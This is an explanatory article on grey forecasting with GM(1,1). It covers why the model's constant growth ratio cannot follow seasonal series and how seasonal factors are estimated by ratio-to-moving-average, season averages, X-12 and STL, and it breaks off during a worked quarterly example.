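# Seasonal adjustment before grey forecasting

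## What is a grey model, and why can it not follow a seasonal series?

Seasonal adjustment before grey forecasting is a method for forecasting a short series of monthly or quarterly figures, such as electricity use or factory output, about a year ahead. The forecaster estimates how far each month or quarter usually stands above or below the general level, removes that pattern from the data, fits a grey model (a smooth exponential curve) to what remains, and adds the pattern back to the forecast. A grey model cannot follow the seasonal pattern itself because its forecasts can only grow or shrink at one fixed rate. This limit follows from the model's algebra, so better data do not remove it.

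### The parts of a time series

A time series is a list of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals. Statisticians commonly split it into three parts. The trend is the slow movement of the general level. The season is a pattern that repeats over a fixed number of observations, called the seasonal period. This is 4 for quarterly data and 12 for monthly data. The irregular part is whatever remains. Trend and season are both clear in the monthly output of Taiwan's machinery industry from 1994 to 1997, which Tseng, Yu and Tzeng (2001) plotted in *Applied Hybrid Grey Model to Forecast Seasonal Time Series*. Output grew over the four years, but dropped sharply each January or February, when plants shut for the Chinese New Year.

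The parts can combine by addition or by multiplication:

$$y_t = T_t + S_t + R_t \qquad \text{or} \qquad y_t = T_t \times S_t \times R_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the observation at time $t$, $T_t$ is the trend, $S_t$ is the seasonal part and $R_t$ is the irregular part. In the additive form, $S_t$ is an amount in the same units as the data. In the multiplicative form, it is a seasonal factor, the ratio of a season's typical value to the underlying level, so 1.20 means 20% above that level.

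OTexts' *6.1 Time series components* recommends the additive form when the seasonal swings stay the same size whatever the level of the series, and the multiplicative form when they grow in proportion to the level, which is common with economic series. Suppose a shop's December sales are 20 units above a level of 100, and some years later 40 units above a level of 200. Subtracting 20 from every December would leave half of the later peak in the data, while dividing by 1.20 removes both peaks. Taking logarithms turns the multiplicative form into the additive one, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a forecaster who prefers subtraction can work on the logged series.

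Dividing each observation by its seasonal factor gives the deseasonalised series, which is not smooth because it still contains the irregular part. A grey model of this series therefore has to fit a trend through some noise, but it no longer has to fit a pattern that repeats every year.

### Deng's grey models

Julong Deng, a professor at the Central China Institute of Science and Technology, founded grey system theory with his paper *Control problems of grey systems* (1982). A "grey" system is one that an observer knows only in part. The usual examples are the economy, the weather and the human body. The theory drew mainly on control theory and operations research, according to *The Comparative Study on System Dynamics and Grey System Theory* (Wang and Huang, 1987). It is meant for problems with "small data and poor information" (Liu, 2016, *Editorial for definitions of key terms in grey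 systems theory*).

The forecasting models followed in 1984. Wei and Xie (2020), in *On unified framework for continuous-time grey models*, trace them to a prior assumption that many systems accumulate and release energy, broadly defined, along an exponential curve. This strong assumption lets the models run on little data, because a forecaster who has already settled the shape of the curve needs only enough observations to estimate its height and steepness. GM(1,1), the basic grey model (one first-order equation, one variable), usually needs at least four observations. Xie (2025), in *Grey system model on time scales*, still describes it as a widely used time series forecasting method.

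Where the assumption holds, the forecasts can be very good. Wei and Xie fitted several models to twelve annual figures for water supply, from 2004 to 2015, and forecast the next three years. A pure exponential, the curve to which GM(1,1) reduces, had an average error of 2.27%, compared with 7.76% for ARIMA, a standard statistical model that forecasts from past values and errors, and 11.18% for a neural network. This test covered only one steadily growing series and three forecasts, so it proves little about grey models in general. Comert, Begashaw and Huynh (2020), in *Improved Grey System Models for Predicting Traffic Parameters*, reviewed earlier results on road traffic and found them mixed. GM(1,1) beat neural networks by 1 to 3 percentage points in one comparison and lost by about 6 in another. *Load Forecasting in the Era of Smart Grids* (2025), a review of methods for predicting electricity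 demand, rates the model well for loads that grow exponentially but poorly for loads that stay level or fluctuate strongly.

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2020) observe in *A novel discrete grey seasonal model and its applications* that most applications of grey models have been to annual data. Annual data have no seasonal pattern, so for many years the problem hardly came up.

### GM(1,1) step by step

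A series that grows by exactly 10% a period, such as 100, 110, 121, 133.1, is an ideal case for the model. We write the observations as $x^{(0)}(1), \dots, x^{(0)}(n)$, where the superscript zero marks the original data.

The first step is accumulation, which replaces the series by its running total:

$$x^{(1)}(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} x^{(0)}(i)$$

In the example, the running totals are 100, 210, 331 and 464.1. Accumulation smooths the data because random ups and downs partly cancel in a sum, and because a running total of positive numbers always rises, even when the original series falls.

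Next comes the background value, the average of two neighbouring running totals:

$$z^{(1)}(k) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[x^{(1)}(k-1) + x^{(1)}(k)\right], \qquad k = 2, \dots, n$$

This gives 155, 270.5 and 397.55. (The definition printed in Comert and colleagues averages $z^{(1)}$ with itself, which is a slip; the terms on the right should be running totals.)

The model then supposes a straight-line relation between each observation and its background value:

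$$x^{(0)}(k) + a\,z^{(1)}(k) = b$$

The two unknowns are $a$, the development coefficient, and $b$, a constant. Ordinary least squares supplies them. The forecaster regresses $x^{(0)}(k)$ on $z^{(1)}(k)$ for $k = 2, \dots, n$; the slope is $-a$ and the intercept is $b$. In matrix form,

$$\begin{bmatrix} a \\ b \end{bmatrix} = (B^{T}B)^{-1}B^{T}Y$$

where $Y$ holds the observations from the second onwards and each row of $B$ is $(-z^{(1)}(k),\ 1)$. In the example $a = -0.0952$ and $b = 95.24$, and the line passes through all three points exactly. A negative $a$ means growth. (Wei and Xie write the equation with the opposite sign, so that growth gives a positive $a$, and Tseng and colleagues write $u$ for $b$.)

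Behind this straight line stands a differential equation for the running total as a smooth function of time:

$$\frac{dx^{(1)}}{dt} + a\,x^{(1)} = b$$

Over one period the running total changes by $x^{(0)}(k)$, and the background value approximates its average height during that period, which is how the regression equation comes out of the differential one. The solution that starts from the first observation is an exponential curve plus a constant:

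$$\hat{x}^{(1)}(k+1) = \frac{b}{a} + C\,e^{-ak}, \qquad \text{where } C = x^{(0)}(1) - \frac{b}{a}$$

The hat marks a fitted or forecast value. This curve describes the running total, so the last step takes differences to get back to the original scale: $\hat{x}^{(0)}(k+1) = \hat{x}^{(1)}(k+1) - \hat{x}^{(1)}(k)$. For the fifth period the example gives 146.26, while growth of exactly 10% would give 146.41. The shortfall comes from averaging two points on a curve as if the curve were straight between them.

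### Why the forecasts cannot turn

Putting the exponential solution into the difference gives the forecasting equation:

$$\hat{x}^{(0)}(k+1) = C\,(1 - e^{a})\,e^{-ak}$$

Only the last term contains $k$. Everything in front of it is a fixed number once the forecaster has estimated $a$ and $b$. Dividing one forecast by the one before it therefore cancels the fixed part:

$$\frac{\hat{x}^{(0)}(k+2)}{\hat{x}^{(0)}(k+1)} = \frac{e^{-a(k+1)}}{e^{-ak}} = e^{-a}$$

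Each value is the previous one times $e^{-a}$, from the second period of the sample to the end of the forecast. The series rises forever if $a$ is negative, falls forever if $a$ is positive, and flattens as $a$ approaches zero. For example, Wei and Xie's water-supply forecasts from the pure exponential are 71.90, 80.61 and 90.38, each about 12.1% above the last.

Suppose a quarterly series runs 80, 90, 110, 120 every year. To follow it, a model would have to multiply by 1.13, 1.22, 1.09 and 0.67 in turn, then repeat. GM(1,1) uses the same multiplier at every step, and no choice of $a$ can make it follow the series, because the required multipliers lie on both sides of 1.

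Accumulation smooths a seasonal series but does not enable the model to follow the seasons. In that quarterly series the running total goes 80, 170, 280, 400, 480, 570, 680, 800, which is close to a straight line and stays within 5% of one in the second year. An exponential curve can fit it closely. But differencing the fitted totals to recover quarterly figures undoes the smoothing, and an error that was small relative to a running total of 600 is large relative to a quarterly figure of 90. Wei and Xie prove a more general version of this point. The differential equation for the running total is equivalent to a simpler one for the original series, which in the notation used here is $dx/dt = -ax$. Its only solutions are exponentials, so accumulation changes how the forecaster estimates the curve but not the shapes the curve can take.

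The usual refinements do not remove this limitation either. Some researchers start the solution from the last observation, or choose the starting value by least squares, which moves the whole curve up or down without changing the ratio. Others weight the two running totals in the background value unequally, which changes the estimate of $a$, but the model still has only one $a$. Zhou and colleagues describe a discrete version, DGM(1,1), that skips the differential equation and regresses each running total directly on the one before. It recovers growth of exactly 10% without the small shortfall above, but its forecasts also have a constant ratio.

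Refitting the model every period does not enable it to follow a seasonal series. Comert and colleagues describe refitting on a rolling window of only four observations, so that $a$ changes as new data arrive. This works tolerably for road-traffic data, although Comert had noticed in earlier work that the forecasts reacted slowly and overshot where the series changed direction. A seasonal series changes direction at least twice a year. Fitted to one year of the quarterly example (80, 90, 110, 120), GM(1,1) estimates growth of about 15% a quarter and forecasts 140 for the next quarter, when the actual value is 80.

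In 2001, Tseng and colleagues argued from the constant ratio that GM(1,1) is insufficient for seasonal data and that a forecaster must remove the seasonality before fitting the model. They knew of no earlier application of grey forecasting to a seasonal series. In their trials on two monthly series, the model did better with deseasonalised data than with raw data. The algebra fully supports their claim that GM(1,1) is insufficient, but removing the seasonality first is necessary only if the forecaster keeps the model unchanged. A forecaster can also change the equation, as Comert and colleagues do by adding sine and cosine terms and Zhou and colleagues do by giving each season its own constant.

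### What the season does to the estimated trend

When GM(1,1) is fitted to a short sample of raw seasonal data, it often fails to draw even a sensible line through the middle of the swings. The quarterly series of 80, 90, 110, 120 has seasonal factors of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 around a constant level of 100, so the correct $a$ is 0, the correct $b$ is 100, and every year totals 400. Fitting GM(1,1) to eight consecutive quarters gives the following results, which depend only on the quarter in which the sample begins.

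| Sample begins in | $a$ | $b$ | Implied change per quarter | Forecast total for the next four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | −0.0215 | 93.6 | +2.2% | 463 |
| Quarter 2 | +0.0213 | 111.1 | −2.1% | 361 |
| Quarter 3 | +0.0216 | 108.6 | −2.1% | 350 |
| Quarter 4 | −0.0212 | 87.6 | +2.1% | 436 |

All four samples contain two complete years of a series with no trend. The grey model fits growth of about 9% a year to two of them and a decline of about 8% a year to the other two. A sample that starts in the weak quarters and ends in the strong ones slopes upwards, and ordinary least squares, working as intended, fits that slope as if it were a trend.

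The sample beginning in quarter 4 opens at the peak of 120, but its forecast depends on the season of the second observation, here the trough of 80, so it is not an exception. Wei and Xie prove that adding any constant to the first observation leaves every later fitted value and forecast unchanged, because the shift in the running total and the shift in $b$ cancel. Only seven of the eight quarterly observations therefore affect the forecast, and with the minimum sample of four, only three do.

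The estimated trend depends as much on where the sample ends as on where it begins. If the sample that begins in quarter 1 stops after six observations instead of eight, its last two values are 80 and 90, and the estimate changes from growth of 2.2% a quarter to a decline of 2.8%. A forecaster who updated the model twice a year would see the estimated trend reverse each time, even though the underlying level had not changed.

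More data reduce the false growth, from 9% a year with two years of data to about 1.7% with four full years beginning in quarter 1. But people choose grey models because they do not have many years of data.

Dividing by the correct seasonal factors would turn each of these samples into a row of 100s and remove the false trends. Real deseasonalised data keep their irregular part, and this noise enters the running totals on the right-hand side of the regression. Wei and Xie note that this biases the estimates unless the noise is zero.

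### How to measure the errors

Comparing forecasts requires a measure of how wrong they are. Write $e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$ for the error at time $t$, the actual value minus the forecast. Over $T$ forecasts, three common measures are the mean absolute error (MAE), the root mean squared error (RMSE) and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE):

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |e_t| \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t^2} \qquad \text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left|\frac{e_t}{y_t}\right|$$

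Some papers, including Tseng and colleagues', report the mean squared error, which is the square of the RMSE. MAE and RMSE are in the units of the data, and RMSE gives large errors extra weight. MAPE is a percentage, so it can be compared between a series in tonnes and one in dollars. Grey forecasting papers most often lead with MAPE.

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, point out that MAPE is infinite or undefined when an actual value is zero, and very large when one is close to zero. It also weights the seasons unequally. Missing by 20 is a 25% error in a quarter with an actual value of 80 but a 17% error in a quarter with an actual value of 120, so a method that does well in the slack season scores better than it should.

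Their alternative, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), divides the MAE of the forecasts by the MAE of a naive method on the data used for fitting. The naive method repeats the last observation. A value below 1 means the forecasts had smaller errors on average than the naive method had on the fitting data. In an example from Hyndman's course *Forecasting in R*, the MAE is 29.98 on new data and 39.43 on the fitting data. The latter is the scaling constant, so the MASE on new data is 29.98/39.43, or 0.76.

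For seasonal series, the choice of naive forecast makes a large difference. The grey forecasts in the first row of the table were 112.0, 114.4, 116.9 and 119.5, against actual values of 80, 90, 110 and 120. Their MAE is 16.0, their RMSE 20.4 and their MAPE 18.5%. Repeating the last observation would have given an average error of 17.1 in the fitting data, because it misses every seasonal change, so the MASE is 0.93. That suggests a slight improvement over the naive forecast, even though the grey forecasts show growth that the series does not have. The seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one seasonal period earlier, is a fairer benchmark. It makes no errors in this artificial series, which leaves the scaled error undefined, but in real data it is often hard to beat.

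All of these measures can describe either in-sample or out-of-sample error. In-sample error is the gap between the fitted curve and the data used to fit it. Out-of-sample error is the gap between forecasts and observations that the forecaster did not use. Only out-of-sample error tests a forecasting method, according to the textbook section *3.4 Evaluating forecast accuracy*, because a flexible model can fit past noise closely without forecasting any better. In Wei and Xie's water-supply comparison, the neural network had an in-sample MAPE of 2.92% and an out-of-sample MAPE of 11.18%. For a support vector regression, another machine-learning method, the figures were 6.05% and 33.29%. Out-of-sample error is not always higher, and the pure exponential did slightly better on the new years than on the old.

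Forecasters usually hold back the last part of the series to test the model. Tseng and colleagues fitted their models to the machinery data for 1994 to 1996 and tested them on the twelve months of 1997. With deseasonalised data, the forecaster has to estimate the seasonal factors, as well as $a$ and $b$, without using the test data. If the factors are estimated from all four years before the last year is set aside, the test year's data influence the forecast.

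## How are the seasonal factors estimated?

Dividing a series by its seasonal factors removes the false trends that GM(1,1) finds in raw quarterly data, but only if the factors are right. The forecaster has to estimate them from the same short series, whose underlying level is unknown and usually changing. Grey forecasting papers mostly use one of two methods. The ratio-to-moving-average method estimates the level separately around each observation. The simpler method compares every season with one average of the whole series, which gives wrong factors when the series grows.

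### The ratio-to-moving-average method

Tseng and colleagues set the method out in six steps. Write $m$ for the seasonal period.

The first step is to average $m$ consecutive observations, moving along the series one observation at a time. The window must cover exactly one seasonal period so that it contains every season once and the highs and lows cancel. In the series 80, 90, 110, 120, repeated every year, any four consecutive quarters average 100, which is the true level. Averages of three consecutive quarters are 93.3, 106.7, 103.3 and 96.7, so they still contain part of the seasonal pattern.

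The second step is centring. An average of four quarters belongs to the midpoint between the second and the third, where there is no observation to compare it with. Averaging two neighbouring moving averages shifts the result onto an observation:

$$M_t = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}y_{t-2} + y_{t-1} + y_t + y_{t+1} + \tfrac{1}{2}y_{t+2}\right)$$

The first and last terms come from the same season, a year apart, and each gets half weight, so every season counts equally. For monthly data, the centred average covers 13 observations, with weights of 1/24 at the two ends and 1/12 in between. *Forecasting the wind power generation in China by seasonal grey forecasting model* (Sui and Qian, 2021) gives the right quarterly weights but misprints the monthly ones, which add up to 2 instead of 1.

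Third, the forecaster divides each observation by its centred average. The ratio $r_t = y_t / M_t$ contains the seasonal and irregular components, but very little of the trend.

Fourth, the forecaster groups the ratios by season and takes a typical value for each. Tseng and colleagues use the median, while Hikmah and Kartikasari (2022), in *Decomposition Method with Application of Grey Model GM(1,1)*, use the mean. The median protects against one unusual year, but only when each season has at least three ratios. Tseng and colleagues fitted their machinery models to three years of monthly data, which yield only two ratios per month, so the median is the same as the mean.

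The fifth step scales the typical ratios $\bar r_s$ so that the factors average 1:

$$f_s = \frac{m\,\bar r_s}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \bar r_j}$$

(Tseng and colleagues scale the factors to an average of 100, which is the same scaling expressed in percentages.) The sixth step divides each observation by the factor for its season to give the deseasonalised series.

For example, a quarterly series might have a level that starts at 100 and grows by 4.6% a quarter, true seasonal factors of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, and no noise.

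| Year and quarter | Observation | Centred average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Q1 | 80.0 | – | – |
| 1, Q2 | 94.1 | – | – |
| 1, Q3 | 120.4 | 109.9 | 1.095 |
| 1, Q4 | 137.3 | 114.2 | 1.202 |
| 2, Q1 | 95.8 | 119.5 | 0.801 |
| 2, Q2 | 112.7 | 125.9 | 0.895 |
| 2, Q3 | 144.1 | 131.6 | 1.095 |
| 2, Q4 | 164.4 | 136.7 | 1.202 |
| 3, Q1 | 114.6 | 143.1 | 0.801 |
| 3, Q2 | 134.9 | 150.7 | 0.895 |
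| 3, Q3 | 172.5 | – | – |
| 3, Q4 | 196.8 | – | – |

The four typical ratios add up to 3.994, so scaling raises each by about 0.15%. The resulting factors are 0.803, 0.897, 1.096 and 1.204, all within 0.4% of their true values. Small errors remain because the level curves upwards within each window and the seasonal swings grow with it, so the highs and lows do not quite cancel.

The table has blanks because a centred average needs half a seasonal period of data on either side. Quarterly data therefore have no average for the first two and last two quarters, and monthly data have none for the first and last six months. This removes a full year of ratios, so two years of data leave only one ratio per season, which is too few to separate the seasonal effect from noise. The most recent half-year, usually the best guide to the year ahead, also contributes no ratios of its own.

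The deseasonalised series still keeps its full length, because the forecaster can divide every observation, including those at the ends, by its factor. According to their definitions, Sui and Qian instead fit the grey model to the centred averages themselves, which would leave it 16 values from 20 quarters of training data.

Scaling the seasonal factors does not change the final GM(1,1) forecasts. If every factor is 5% too large, the deseasonalised series is about 5% too low. GM(1,1) then estimates the same $a$ and a proportionally smaller $b$, so its forecasts are also about 5% too low, and multiplying them by the oversized factors cancels the error exactly. Scaling keeps the factors true ratios to the level and the deseasonalised series on the scale of the original.

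*A Novel Grey Seasonal Model for Natural Gas Production Forecasting* (2023) takes a moving average of a moving average but assigns the result to the last observation in the window instead of the middle one. With quarterly data and a two-term second average, each observation is therefore divided by an average that is two quarters out of date. If the series grows 4.6% a quarter, all the ratios are about 9% too large. As long as growth is steady, the excess is much the same in every season and cancels in the forecast. If growth speeds up or slows down, some ratios are inflated more than others, and the difference distorts the seasonal factors.

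### Season averages, and how growth gets into them

The simpler method divides the average of all first quarters by the average of all the data, and does the same for the other quarters:

$$f_s = \frac{\bar y_s}{\bar y}$$

An online textbook from eCampusOntario gives this formula for a seasonal index, and it needs no moving average and loses no observations. It is also the definition behind SGM(1,1), the seasonal grey model that Wang, Li and Pei (2018), in *A seasonal GM(1,1) model for forecasting the electricity consumption*, proposed for the electricity use of China's primary industries. Their model builds the factors into the accumulation step:

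$$x_s^{(1)}(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{x^{(0)}(i)}{f_s(i)}$$

This is the running total of the deseasonalised series, so SGM(1,1) amounts to deseasonalising the data and then fitting GM(1,1). Sui and Qian restate the factor as a season's mean divided by the mean of all seasons, as do Wang and Li (2024) in *A novel seasonal grey prediction model with fractional order accumulation*. The denominator is one fixed number for the whole sample, not a trend, so the factor does not measure how far the season moves a value from its trend, although both papers describe it that way.

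(The name is a trap for anyone comparing papers. Hikmah and Kartikasari use "SGM(1,1)" for a model that works on rolling one-year totals, and the label also covers a model that fits a separate GM(1,1) to each season's observations. Neither of these uses seasonal factors.)

In a series without a trend, season averages work well. In a growing series the fourth quarter of every year comes nine months after the first, so its average is higher even if there is no season at all. To see by how much, suppose the level is multiplied by $g$ every quarter and the true factors are $S_1, \dots, S_4$. The observation in quarter $s$ of year $j$ is then $L\,g^{4j+s}S_s$, where $L$ is a constant. Averaging over complete years gives each quarter the same average of $g^{4j}$, which cancels when we divide by the overall mean:

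$$f_s = \frac{S_s\,g^{s}}{\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} S_i\,g^{i}}$$

The estimated factor is the true factor times the growth within the year, rescaled. This formula does not include the number of years, so collecting more years of data does not reduce the error.

If a series grows 4.6% a quarter and has no seasonal pattern, all four factors should be 1. Season averages instead give 0.934, 0.977, 1.021 and 1.068, so the first is about 7% too low and the last about 7% too high. The error in these two quarters is roughly one and a half times the quarterly growth rate. With the same annual growth in monthly data, the January and December factors are wrong by about 8%. If growth is only 0.5% a quarter, the error is under 1%, which few forecasters would notice. In a declining series, the early factors are too high and the late ones too low. Zhou and colleagues fitted SGM(1,1) to quarterly air pollution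 in Changzhou and obtained $a = 0.0275$, a fall of 2.7% a quarter, which would make the first-quarter factor about 4% too high.

Dividing by these factors removes the growth within each year as well as the seasonal pattern, so the deseasonalised series stays flat for four quarters and then jumps 20%. GM(1,1) fits a smooth curve through these jumps, which restores the growth within the year. Reseasonalising then multiplies the curve by factors that contain the same growth, so it is counted twice. As a result, the forecasts rise too steeply from the first quarter to the fourth and drop back at the turn of the year.

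If the curve had exactly the right level and slope, forecasts for a series with no seasonality would be 7% too low in the first quarter and 7% too high in the fourth. GM(1,1) fitted to five complete years of the staircase instead estimates growth of 4.4% a quarter, slightly below the true 4.6%. The estimate is low because the steps lie above the true trend early in each year and below it late in the year, so the sample starts above the trend and ends below it. The forecasts for the sixth year are 8.0% and 3.9% too low in the first two quarters, and 0.4% and 4.8% too high in the last two. These errors are the same whatever the true seasonal factors are. With factors from the ratio-to-moving-average method, the forecast errors are less than 1%.

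### The same error in real data

Sui and Qian's figures for China's wind power make a good check because they estimated the seasonal factors in three ways from the same 20 quarters, 2012 to 2016. Their SGM(1,1) has $a = -0.0453$, which is growth of 4.6% a quarter. The second row of the table below shows their seasonal averages after dividing out growth at that rate and rescaling.

| Method | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
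|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season averages | 0.92 | 1.08 | 0.83 | 1.16 |
| Season averages, growth divided out | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.81 | 1.09 |
| Ratio to moving average | 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.82 | 1.07 |
| Holt–Winters | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 1.08 |

Holt–Winters is a standard forecasting method that updates its estimates of level, growth and season together after each new observation. Its seasonal factors agree with the moving-average factors to within 0.01 in every quarter. The season averages differ from both by 7 or 8% in the first and last quarters, in the direction the formula predicts, and dividing out the growth removes almost all of the difference. Because of this error, the season averages put the peak in the fourth quarter, at 16% above the level, while the other methods put it in the second.

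Sui and Qian say that the usual way of calculating the index does not suit series with a long-term trend, but they do not work out the size of the error. Forecasting texts outside the grey literature also describe the problem, and one on InformIT says that simple seasonal averages have "real drawbacks" when a series has a trend.

This affected the forecasts of Zhou and colleagues, who fitted SGM(1,1) to the same kind of data for 2011 to 2015 and obtained nearly the same growth rate and factors (0.919, 1.089, 0.839 and 1.153). Their first-quarter forecasts for 2016, 2017 and 2018 were 12%, 19% and 31% too low. Their fourth-quarter forecasts were much closer, at 0.8% too high, 7.6% too low and 2.0% too high.

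The factors account for only part of these errors. If we divide the spurious growth out of the factors and leave the fitted trend alone, the forecasts for the four quarters of 2016 are 5.3%, 7.2%, 2.3% and 5.6% too low. These errors are fairly even across the year, which suggests that the remaining error comes from the trend. Wind power was growing faster than the fitted trend, and the inflated fourth-quarter factor had masked this. Over all twelve quarters, the MAPE falls only from 10.1% to 9.7%. The forecast for the first quarter of 2018 is still 26% too low, so something besides the estimation method went wrong there.

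A forecaster who has only season averages can correct the factors as in the table, by dividing each one by $g^s$ and rescaling. This works if growth was fairly steady and the sample consists of complete years. The model fitted to the staircase gives a usable estimate of $g$. Dividing each observation by the average of its own year and then averaging these ratios by season does not correct the factors, because it removes the growth between years but not the growth within them. Under steady growth, it gives exactly the same wrong factors as the season averages.

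The uncorrected factors are right in one case, when the grey model forecasts totals for full cycles. *An Improved Grey Prediction Model Integrating Periodic Decomposition and Aggregation* (2025) adds up each cycle, forecasts the totals, and then splits each forecast total back into seasons. A season's share of the annual total should include the growth within the year, because a forecast of annual totals contains none. If the shares are simple historical averages and growth is steady, the growth is counted once and the forecast is correct. Season averages therefore cause errors only when combined with a trend fitted to quarterly or monthly data, as in SGM(1,1).

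### Standardising each season

Seasons can differ in how much they vary as well as in their average. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2005), in *Hybrid grey model to forecast monitoring series with seasonality*, compared seasonal indices with a second way of deseasonalising, which they based on the standard normal distribution. The usual form of such a standardisation subtracts the season's mean $\bar y_s$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma_s$:

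$$u_t = \frac{y_t - \bar y_s}{\sigma_s}$$

The forecaster then models $u_t$ and reverses the calculation at the end. On four years of monthly monitoring data, GM(1,1) with seasonal indices had the smallest errors, followed by a conventional periodic function and then the standardised version. The mean absolute error with indices was 31% below that of the periodic function.

This result comes from one data set, but there are good reasons to expect it. Four years of monthly data contain 48 observations, and standardising requires estimates of 12 means and 12 standard deviations, each from four numbers. In a growing series, the standard deviation of the four Januaries mostly measures growth from year to year. Subtracting season means also leaves a series that rises in yearly steps, for the same reason that dividing by season averages does. Standardised values are centred on zero, so about half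 of them are negative, while GM(1,1) is built for positive data whose running total rises. The forecaster would have to add a constant before fitting the model, and the choice of constant would affect the forecast because the model is an exponential without a constant term.

### X-12, X-13 and STL

Many statistical offices, which work with longer series, estimate seasonal factors with software from the US Census Bureau. X-12-ARIMA and its successor, X-13ARIMA-SEATS, build on an older procedure, X-11, which starts like the ratio-to-moving-average method and then repeats the steps with better estimates. Wang and Sun (2021) took the trend for their grey model from X-12 and printed the formulas in *Monthly pork price forecasting method based on Census X12-GM(1,1) combination model*.

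The first round divides the data by a centred 12-month average. X-12 does not then take one typical ratio per month for the whole sample. It smooths each month's ratios across neighbouring years with a 3×3 average, meaning a three-year average of three-year averages. For January of year $j$, with $r_j$ the ratio for that month, this is

$$\hat S_j = \tfrac{1}{9}\left(r_{j-2} + 2r_{j-1} + 3r_j + 2r_{j+1} + r_{j+2}\right)$$

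After scaling, these factors give a first deseasonalised series. The second round estimates the trend again from that series, using Henderson weights, which follow bends in a trend more closely than equal weights can. Henderson weights can be used here only because the first round has removed most of the seasonal pattern, so the window no longer has to span a full year. A longer 3×5 average, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 divided by 15, then smooths the new ratios to this trend and gives the final factors. A last Henderson average separates the final trend from the irregular part.

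Wang and Sun's account needs two corrections. Their scaling step subtracts a 12-month average of the factors, which is correct for additive factors, but multiplicative factors should be divided by that average. They also describe the seasonal factor in words as the monthly average divided by the total average. That is the season-average method, but their formulas use a different one.

Because each year has its own average, the factors can change gradually. If December sales slowly spread into November, the December factor falls over several years instead of staying at one compromise value. The factors are also noisier, because however long the series is, a 3×3 average reduces random variation only about as much as a plain average of four ratios, and a 3×5 average about as much as one of six.

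The Census Bureau programs also do three things that the six-step method does not. They reduce the weight of ratios unusually far from the rest, so that one strike or flood does not distort a month's factor for years. They can extend the series with statistical forecasts before averaging, which fills in the missing half-year at the end. They can also use regression to estimate calendar effects, such as those of the number of working days in a month or a holiday that moves.

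Moving holidays affect much of the data in grey forecasting papers. The Chinese New Year, which closes Taiwan's machinery plants, falls in January in some years and in February in others. Fixed factors for the two months average over both cases, so they imply a moderate dip in each month when the actual series has a deep dip in one of them. More years of data do not help, because the effect moves with the holiday. Wang and Sun ran X-12 without holiday adjustment.

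STL, short for seasonal and trend decomposition using Loess, reaches similar results by a different kind of smoothing. Loess fits a small weighted regression around each point. STL applies it to all the Januaries, then all the Februaries, and so on. It subtracts this seasonal component, smooths what remains to get the trend, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle. It can give outliers less weight, and it works with any seasonal period, not only 4 and 12. The user decides how quickly the factors may change or holds them constant. Since a local regression can run up to the last observation, STL does not lose half a period at each end, although its estimates there are less certain. Its decomposition is additive, so a forecaster who wants multiplicative factors has to apply it to the logged series and convert back. It also does not adjust for calendar effects.

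People choose grey models for short series, which have too little data for much of this machinery. Unless the series is extended, a complete 3×3 average needs six years of data to give five ratios for the same month, and a complete 3×5 average needs eight years. With less data, X-12 uses shorter, asymmetric averages, and its factors will often be close to those from the six-step method. Outlier and calendar adjustments can still help with four or five years of data if there is a known strike or moving holiday to adjust for. Drifting factors are harder to justify, because two or three ratios per month are too few to distinguish drift from noise. Unlike fixed factors, they also require the forecaster to choose which factors to use for the forecast year. The simplest choice is to reuse those of the last observed year, but X-12 and STL estimate these from the least data.

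## How does the procedure run from raw data to forecast?

The whole procedure takes four steps: estimate the factors, divide the data by them, fit GM(1,1), and multiply the forecast by the factors again. An invented series lets us check each step against the right answer:

80, 113, 138, 87, 90, 128, 155, 98, 101, 144, 175, 111

The series covers three years of quarterly data. Its underlying level starts at 100 and grows by 3% a quarter. The true seasonal factors are 0.80, 1.10, 1.30 and 0.80, and the only noise comes from rounding to whole numbers. Continuing the same pattern for a fourth year gives 114.1, 161.5, 196.6 and 124.6, so a good method should forecast values close to these. The tables below show rounded figures, but the calculations use full precision.

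### Step 1: the factors

The first centred average, for the third quarter of year 1, is (40 + 113 + 138 + 87 + 45)/4 = 105.75, where 40 and 45 are half of the first and fifth observations. The ratio of that quarter's observation to the average is 138/105.75 = 1.3050.

| Year and quarter | Observation | Centred average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Q1 | 80 | – | – |
| 1, Q2 | 113 | – | – |
| 1, Q3 | 138 | 105.75 | 1.3050 |
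| 1, Q4 | 87 | 108.88 | 0.7991 |
| 2, Q1 | 90 | 112.88 | 0.7973 |
| 2, Q2 | 128 | 116.38 | 1.0999 |
| 2, Q3 | 155 | 119.13 | 1.3012 |
| 2, Q4 | 98 | 122.50 | 0.8000 |
| 3, Q1 | 101 | 127.00 | 0.7953 |
| 3, Q2 | 144 | 131.13 | 1.0982 |
| 3, Q3 | 175 | – | – |
| 3, Q4 | 111 | – | – |

Each quarter has two ratios. Their means add up to 3.9980, so multiplying by 4/3.9980 makes the factors average 1.

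| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ratio | 0.7963 | 1.0990 | 1.3031 | 0.7995 |
| Seasonal factor | 0.7967 | 1.0996 | 1.3037 | 0.8000 |
| True factor | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 0.80 |

The largest error is 0.4%, in the first quarter.

### Steps 2 and 3: the deseasonalised series and the grey model

Dividing each observation by its factor gives the third column of the next table. The last two columns are the inputs to GM(1,1).

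| Year and quarter | True level | Deseasonalised | Running total | Background value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Q1 | 100.00 | 100.41 | 100.41 | – |
| 1, Q2 | 103.00 | 102.76 | 203.18 | 151.79 |
| 1, Q3 | 106.09 | 105.85 | 309.03 | 256.10 |
| 1, Q4 | 109.27 | 108.76 | 417.78 | 363.41 |
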